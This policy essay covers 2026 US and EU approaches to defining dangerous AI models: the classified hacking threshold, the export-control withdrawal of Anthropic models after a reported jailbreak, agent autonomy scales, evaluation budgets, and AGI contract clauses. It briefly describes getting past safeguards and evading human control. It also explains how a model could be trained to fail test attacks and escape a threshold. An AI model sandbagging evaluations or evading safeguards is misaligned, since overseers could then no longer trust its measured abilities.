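On 2 June 2026, months before Newsom's office proposed that California set its own standards, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal officials to define a dangerous capability in secret. Under the order, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its hacking ability reaches a classified level. A later president can cancel an executive order. The first federal definition of a dangerous model, which was public, ended that way.

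### The public definition of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order on AI that created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities qualified even if its developer had added safeguards.

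The order also set a temporary compute threshold to make the reporting duties easier to apply. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, to include small, specialised models. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model weights and their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release anything.

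Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Its compute threshold was as rough a guide to danger as the EU's, but any developer could work out in advance whether it applied to them.

### What the June order says

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with frontier models in its third section. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term.

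| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers it covers | Weapons, hacking and evasion of human control, among others | Hacking |
| Test in practice | Training compute | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Who sets the threshold | The president at first, then the Commerce Department | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Who can check the result | Anyone who knows the training compute | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
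| Consequence | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary early access for the government |

The NSA is the US agency that intercepts communications and protects military and intelligence networks. Its director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but makes the decision. The order is ambiguous about whether that decision covers only where to set the threshold or also whether a particular model meets it. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to setting the threshold, while a later clause provides only that developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as giving the director the final say on both.

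The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. That release may come well before the public one. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government two days would still be following the order.

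The section ends with a statement that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That statement covers only the section, so it does not stop an agency from using another law to block a model, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### How the text took shape

The order grew out of alarm over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. Late that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, met with technology and security companies and, separately, with their trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), officials were then considering whether to require Pentagon safety tests for models used by federal, state and local governments.

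Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May at a ceremony with the heads of leading AI companies, but he pulled out hours beforehand. BGR, a lobbying firm, attributes this to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* also mentions opposition from technology executives. The leading developers had already reviewed the draft.

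The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30. The other notable change added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. The order kept the classified threshold. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war", since the government would still decide what counted as a covered model.

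So industry mostly influenced how long the government could hold a model, which affects every release schedule, and had hardly any influence on the definition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had another chance to shape the framework when they commented on a draft before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

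Anthropic had launched two models that June, Claude Mythos 5 and a version for the general public, Claude Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

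The letter followed a day of hurried exchanges. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that security researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the treasury secretary.

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow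 technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if this justified a recall, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

Outsiders could not tell who was right because neither the technical details nor any independent check of them was public. The classified process in the June order would not have settled the disagreement even if it had been ready, because it tests how good a model is at hacking, and the disagreement was about how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.

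### What exactly was the controlled item?

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents. According to Rasser, the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on "deemed export" rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department had probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without the public comment that a new regulation needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

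The controls apply only if someone exports an item. The model weights most easily count as such an item, because they are technology that a person could copy and carry abroad. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff, including researchers it might need to fix the problem.

A second possibility is the model's answers. The rules cover information necessary for developing or using controlled goods, which include software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such software might count as such information. This would justify a ban on every answer, including help with a cover letter, only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

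The letter seems to have gone further and controlled access to the running model, which has the weakest legal basis of the three. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

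The letter identified the controlled item by product name and described no level of ability that other companies could compare with their own models. Rozenshtein calls it "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since the company sought limits on military use of its models. The government's stated reasons would also explain why it singled out one company, because they included Anthropic's response to a warning as well as what Fable 5 could do. If so, the company's conduct mattered at least as much as the model's capability.

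The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The cybersecurity reporter Derek Johnson described an agreement to redeploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers against jailbreaks. Anthropic does not object to such a power in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a model that third-party assessors found unacceptably risky, and that the process should protect against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

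### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, it launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

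Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do this. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the company complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". The Center firmly opposes Trump, but the inference is hard to avoid. A developer that declines a request risks a letter like Lutnick's, and even two weeks without its best model would hurt it far more than a delayed launch.

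Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that compulsory licensing would need a basis in statute and that courts would quickly stop a scheme without one. A company that agrees to wait has nothing to challenge, so the government may get much of the effect of a licence without having to show it has the power to require one.

Other critics think the order is too weak. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated copy of the order from the think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri calls it "untenable" that companies building the equivalent of cyber weapons can choose whether to involve the government. The two complaints can both be true, because a developer on good terms with the White House might safely ignore the framework, while one on bad terms might have to comply with every request.

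### A framework only some companies have seen

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it declined to publish it. The order classifies the testing process and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. An official told Axios that if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Staff reviewed the text with companies the next day, and those not invited learned nothing about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

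The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. They arguably needed it most, because they cannot withdraw a model's published weights if the government objects later.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) objected that officials were applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities", while two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing enormous share sales. Investors could not know what could delay the companies' next products.

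On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal communications. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified part of the framework or it repeats some of the classified threshold. The third is an odd claim to make about a finished text that officials had already discussed with companies.

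### Which models are covered?

The public still did not know this in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists it with two other unanswered questions: who has access to the framework, and whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and a ban on sharing would end such testing or delay it until after release.

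Outsiders can't say with confidence that any particular model is covered. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 look like obvious candidates, but the government restricted all three before the threshold was due, so the restrictions don't show that any of them meets it. The order also doesn't specify what happens if a developer and the government disagree about whether a model is covered.

Conner describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced. That resembles the EU's definition and may prove right in practice, but the order mentions only hacking ability. A narrow model trained to break into networks could therefore meet the order's test but not Conner's, while an advanced general-purpose model with mediocre hacking skills could meet only Conner's.

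### Hacking and nothing else

Any of the three dangers that Biden's order gave as examples could bring a model into its category. The 2026 order would cover a model that helped a novice make a pathogen, or one that tended to deceive its developers, only if the model was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

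The reasons for starting with hacking are reasons to treat biology differently, perhaps with stricter limits on release, but they don't justify having no federal threshold for it. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and tests of hacking ability are much better than tests of help with biological weapons. A month's warning also lets defenders use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. No comparable repair is possible in 30 days against a new pathogen.

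The order also misses some models very good at hacking. Its access period counts back from a planned release, so it never begins for a model that a company doesn't plan to release. James Sanders of CNAS warned in June that this could encourage developers to use more of their models only internally. The unreleased prototype in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might have passed any threshold the NSA chose, but OpenAI would still have had no date by which to offer the government access.

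### What secrecy protects

The order doesn't say why the threshold is classified, but there is a good case for secrecy. If the NSA covered any model that completed 12 of 20 test attacks, a developer that had seen the attacks could train its model to fail nine of them and keep its other hacking skills. The model would escape coverage but remain as dangerous as before. Officials can also base classified tests on information they can't discuss in public, such as flaws they have found in real systems or the methods of foreign intelligence services, which could make the tests far more realistic than those run on practice networks. And the NSA, unlike a developer, doesn't lose revenue when a model crosses the threshold.

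Most of these benefits, though, come from hiding the attacks rather than the number 12. A developer that knew only the number would have to make its model worse at hacking in general to be sure of staying below it, which would be a good result if 12 were the right level. As Sanders notes, evaluators often keep test questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks.

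Because the level is classified, the NSA can hold it steady or raise it as the best models improve, without a public dispute each time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes this freedom as a problem, since the government can widen or narrow its review without notice or consultation. Secrecy also has some value in keeping foreign hackers from learning what level of attack worries American defenders.

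A classified definition creates problems first for developers. Ropes & Gray warns that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the criteria, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. A start-up with a strong coding model can ask the government and perhaps lose a month to a competitor while it waits, or it can release the model and hope it isn't covered. After June, most lawyers would probably advise it to ask, so a secret threshold could bring under governance many models that fall well below it.

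Courts could do little to help, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and designation has no compulsory consequence that a judge could overturn. Nobody outside the process can question the NSA about its threshold, as critics questioned OpenAI about its Critical threshold, or notice if the agency treats a favoured company's model more gently than a rival's. Conner imagines officials choosing one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and not the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but voters might never find out if it did.

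Companies also keep parts of their definitions secret. Anthropic withheld its list of worrying biological abilities, but it at least published the threshold that the list was meant to explain.

A compromise would be to keep the attacks classified, publish the threshold in words, and report after each release whether the model had met it. Some members of Congress have proposed a public scale. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have done the post-release reporting, as it was already publishing reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause its reviews while they implemented the order. By November, the centre had a new name and instructions to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for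 AI safety* (2026).

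## Tool or agent: how the label sets the scope of a test and a law

Any test of a model's hacking ability, classified or public, requires decisions about which software the model can use, how long it can work and whether a person approves each step. Because the same model can serve as a tool or an agent, these choices largely determine which one the tester is examining. A tool gives a person an answer and leaves them to act on it, while an agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software to carry them out.

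### The argument over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of very advanced AI. One of his complaints in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Karnofsky thought developers could get most of the benefit of advanced AI from tools, at much less risk. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that it had not answered this point with a clear written argument.

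Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why tools would become agents. A business that lets its software act will outcompete one that waits for a person to approve every step. Even a customer who only wants advice has a reason to prefer an agent, which should give better answers because it can choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and which other programs to consult.

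In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a third possibility, in which advanced AI is a large collection of services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and none needs long-term goals of its own. Drexler did not expect these services to make agents harmless or rare. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

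Gwern was right about the market, since companies now sell agents in large numbers. But much of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict text, not from acting. A developer can later turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to other programs, returns the results to the model and repeats the process. A regulator who has only the model can't tell whether it will become a tool or an agent.

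### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have long used scales to classify automation instead of two labels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to a ten-level one for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and also cites the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by what is left for the user to do.

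| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, faces a high risk or needs approval |
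| 5 | Observer | The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch |

Other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including a 2023 scale by Google DeepMind researchers in which the AI is the consultant and a person has to call on it. On that scale, only the top level is called "agent", while Feng and colleagues use the word for all five of their levels. A rule for "agents" or "level 3" would therefore cover different products depending on which scale its drafters had in mind.

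These levels also describe what a model is allowed to do on its own more than how capable it is. A company could put a highly skilled hacking model at level 1 by having a person approve every command, while letting a clumsy one run unsupervised at level 5.

### How the set-up changes a test result

A tester can ask a model questions, give it tools such as a command line, or place it in a scaffold that keeps it working for hours. The phrase "tool-augmented" in OpenAI's Critical threshold leaves the choice of tools open. The tester also has to choose a budget, usually a maximum number of tokens.

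*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how much a test's token budget can affect its result. The institute measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. On hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

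A change of that size can move a model across a published level. *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The checkpoint concerns programming, so AISI's results don't show that any model reached it. But if a developer used the same range for hacking, the model with the 40-minute horizon would fall below it on the small budget and within it on the large one.

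In a more direct example, no model that AISI tested could finish the 32-step attack on a practice corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a limit of 20 million would have placed every model, even Claude Mythos Preview, below the common threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, which depends on completing the attack. AISI pointed out in an earlier study of the same network that an attacker who can pay for more tokens needs no extra skill to use them.

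The 14-hour estimate is rough. AISI warned when it first used these hacking tasks to estimate time horizons that only six of them took a person eight hours or more. Larger budgets also don't help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models could summarise earlier work when they ran short of space and submit new answers after a failed attempt. Going from the usual budget to a much larger one added about 12 percentage points on two sets of very hard questions, one in mathematics and one across academic subjects. It added only 0.3 points on a software benchmark that already allowed a large budget, and almost nothing on medical conversations.

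Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work. In the hacking tests, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded. This feedback is realistic, since a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. With a fixed token budget that was adequate for last year's models, testers could therefore miss a growing share of what the next ones can do.

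A model may also use up its token budget without making progress. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's success rate on a hacking benchmark hardly changed as the simulated token budget grew, although the model had reached its token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts.

Small technical settings can have even larger effects. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a security test that cut off the model Qwen3.6 at its first line break, before it had given an answer. Fixing this and a related setting raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Another test capped answers at five tokens, below the minimum accepted by the service running GPT-5.4, so every request failed. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model answered 81.4 percent of the questions correctly. A low score should count as evidence of safety only if the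 tester has checked for faults like these.

Adding a scaffold doesn't always make much difference. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering directly with the same models in three scaffolds, using tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two of the scaffolds lowered the combined scores by less than one point. The third, which split each question into parts, lowered them by 7.3 points, largely because it dropped the multiple-choice options. Its effect also varied by model. On the flattery test, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with this scaffold, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a score for the model alone will hold for a product built on it.

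### Who chooses the set-up

Developers choose most of these settings when they test their own models. Anthropic's staff made cautious choices for Opus 4.6. They gave the model tools, studied its failures and improved their prompts. They also tested several versions from different stages of training and often reported the best result.

The tests did not settle whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, which was then one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could easily have ruled this out if the model had scored below a certain level, but it had roughly reached that level, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better scaffolding would let the model replace an entry-level researcher. They may well have been right, but they were judging an agent that nobody had built. OpenAI had a similar problem in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, when it relied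 on the model's lack of "long-range autonomy" without having a robust test for such autonomy.

The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says the Code requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them in ways that draw out what they can do in practice, including with tools and scaffolds. The provider still chooses which tools and scaffolds to use.

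The right budget for a test depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a large budget shows what a well-funded group could do, while a small one shows what almost anyone could do. They want evaluators to report results across a range of budgets. If a capability threshold specified both the budget and the tools, testers who disagreed would at least be judging the same thing.

### Agents under the EU AI Act

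The EU AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice that saves legislators from rewriting the law whenever the technology changes. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that works alone for days can both meet this definition.

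In November 2025 the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked the Commission to clarify its view, warning that the definition might not capture what agents do on their own (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). A bank transfer, for example, is an action, and the Act's list of outputs contains no actions. The Commission's 2026 position, set out in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". This seems right, because the words "such as" leave the list open, and an agent makes a transfer by generating a command that the bank's software carries out. But the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says it will consider further steps if needed.

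The law therefore covers agents, but the duties that apply depend on what an agent is for and who supplies it. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on a model that poses systemic risk and was made by another developer. An employer uses the agent to screen CVs, rank candidates, interview them by chat and send rejections.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
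| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, give the software company the documentation it needs |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Make clear to candidates that they are chatting with an AI. From December 2027, also manage risks, keep the agent accurate and secure, and build in logs and human oversight |
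| Employer | Deployer, the Act's word for a business that uses a system | From December 2027, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs and inform candidates. Data-protection law also restricts fully automated decisions about people |

The agent is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and it would be so even if it did little without approval. If the software company had sold a general office assistant instead, the company's duties would depend on how it described the product. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarise, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

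If the software company properly excludes recruitment and the employer adapts the assistant for it anyway, the employer takes on the provider's duties. The company would normally have to help by supplying documentation, explaining known limitations and giving access for testing. Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, it doesn't have to help if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the product for high-risk use, so an employer with no engineers could be responsible for a system it can't inspect.

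Suppose the software company builds a coding agent on the same model. Nannini and colleagues classify this agent as mainly bringing transparency duties, along with product-security rules if its code goes into other products. Yet an agent that can write and run programs is much closer than a CV-ranking agent to the hacking that company frameworks address.

The model developer remains responsible for systemic risk, but it can't foresee every set of tools customers will connect to its model. The software company chooses those tools, and its scaffold might greatly increase the model's hacking ability. But a scaffold adds no training compute, so the software company does not become the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third rule.

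Gardhouse and colleagues think this reflects a wider mismatch between the Act and AI agents. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. It also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense for image-recognition software, but an agent that allocates scarce housing aid may have no single correct answer to be measured against.

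Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the Act covers agents in principle, but they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. They advise providers to focus less on what to call the product and more on listing everything it does, including its outside actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

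### Which products count in the AI Agent Index

Researchers who want to study agents also have to define them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, started with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, a product had to meet four requirements for agency:

- it can do most of a task without constant input from the user
- it can pursue a broad goal, which in practice means reliably making at least three tool calls by itself
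- it can change things on a computer, not just talk
- it can adapt to new and loosely specified tasks

The system also had to matter, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion or because enough people had searched for it. Finally, it had to be publicly available, ready to use and suitable for general purposes.

These criteria are sensible for studying popular products, but they exclude several agents that a regulator might care about. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work by writing code, but GitHub Copilot did not qualify. A dedicated hacking agent would be too specialised for the Index, as would the recruitment agent that EU law treats as high-risk. The prototype from OpenAI's test that ended at Hugging Face would not qualify either, because the company never offered it to the public.

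Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of published safety information on each of the 30 products in the Index and found nothing in 135 of 240 cases. Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 products had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 products there was no information about outside testing. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that gives users almost no chance to intervene while it carries out tasks, was among the most autonomous products in the Index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of it as an agent.

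Developers may have run tests they did not publish, and only four companies gave the researchers substantive comments. The Index also excludes tests of the underlying model by design. Nearly all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long safety reports, so a product with "no evaluation" may still use a model that has been tested. But Gringras's results suggest that a report on the model may not be enough, particularly if the agent's builder has changed how the model receives its tasks.

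### Whether agents need their own legal category

A separate category for agents would place duties on the company that turns a model into an agent. That company knows which tools the agent can use and which actions it can take without approval, but under current EU law it may have few duties if the product falls outside the list of sensitive uses. Legislators could require it to test the finished agent and publish the results, which most developers in the Index have not done voluntarily.

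The definition might not last long, though. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in February 2025, and the team substantially revised its criteria for the second edition a year later. Legislators usually can't revise a definition as easily as researchers can. Still, the Act's rules for general-purpose models were also added late, and a category can be useful even if it needs revising.

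Relabelling may be harder to prevent. A company could add a confirmation button and argue that its product now only assists a person, even if users click it without reading. Feng and colleagues list such "meaningless approvals" as a problem at level 4. A company could also sell a kit for building agents and leave the customer to switch on the automatic mode. Thirteen of the 30 products in the Index are business platforms, and many of them already work roughly this way, so their sellers could claim with little change that customers had built the agents.

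Rules based on specific actions would be harder to avoid. A law could require testing for any product that can run code on other people's computers without a person approving each command. It would apply whether the seller called the product an agent, an assistant or a workflow. Legislators would still have to decide which actions to list and what counts as approval, and they would probably have to update the list as agents gained new abilities. But an inspector could check a product's permissions, which is easier than deciding how autonomous it is.

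## General intelligence and superintelligence as triggers in contracts and bills

Autonomy is hard to judge by itself, and some contracts and bills combine it with broader capabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence means one that far surpasses them. For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

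### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI turned to Microsoft in 2019 because it needed money for computing power. In its announcement, OpenAI offered to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which left AGI out of the deal. The aim was to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this exclusion, The Information reported, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

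The definition came from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording through the companies' later announcements. The 36-page 2019 contract, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, has a nearly identical definition, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

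The definition is clear enough for a mission statement but too vague for a contract. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best specialists. "Work" could include nursing and plumbing, in which case no system without a body is likely to qualify. "Most" could be measured by wages or by number of workers. Suppose a system outperforms people at all office work and nothing else, in a country where office work earns 60 percent of wages but employs 40 percent of workers. OpenAI could announce AGI based on the share of wages, and Microsoft could dispute it based on the share of workers.

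The early terms settled such disputes by letting OpenAI's non-profit board, which then had six members, determine when the company had "attained AGI", which Microsoft's licences would not cover, as VentureBeat reported in November 2023. A broad reading of the definition would have let OpenAI declare AGI sooner and withhold its best systems from Microsoft, its largest investor. But OpenAI had reasons to use this power carefully, because it still hoped to raise much more money from Microsoft.

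Two lawyers told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide such a question. Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago saw no legal obstacle, but said a "big dispute" was possible if the non-profit's mission conflicted with Microsoft's interest in profit. Suzy Fulton, who advises start-ups, noted that the board had a duty to the mission and that most of its members held no shares in OpenAI. That safeguard depended on who sat on the board. By the end of the month, the board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, he had returned to the job, and five of the six directors had lost or given up their seats.

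In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described and Willison quotes. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this test as an addition to the charter's definition, which would require a system to meet both.

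The extra condition favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It also made some commercial sense, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full. But it served the clause's original purpose badly, because a system could be dangerous in the wrong hands long before it could earn $100 billion, and Microsoft would have kept access to it in the meantime. The companies could still have disagreed about whether a system met the threshold, since an "ability" to generate profits is a forecast.

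It is unclear how much Microsoft stood to lose. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 the companies made a new agreement that took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (summarised in OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached.

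| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Effect of reaching AGI | Who would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models | Ends | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | End once the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End once the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that comes first | OpenAI |
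| Compute limits on any AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | No longer apply | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | None: it runs through 2032 and includes models made after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Neither |

Microsoft's most important gain was that AGI would no longer end its access to OpenAI's models. It could also now develop AGI on its own, which the old terms had ruled out until 2030, according to The Decoder. As Nolan wrote in Fortune, the company kept most of what it valued and gained a large shareholding.

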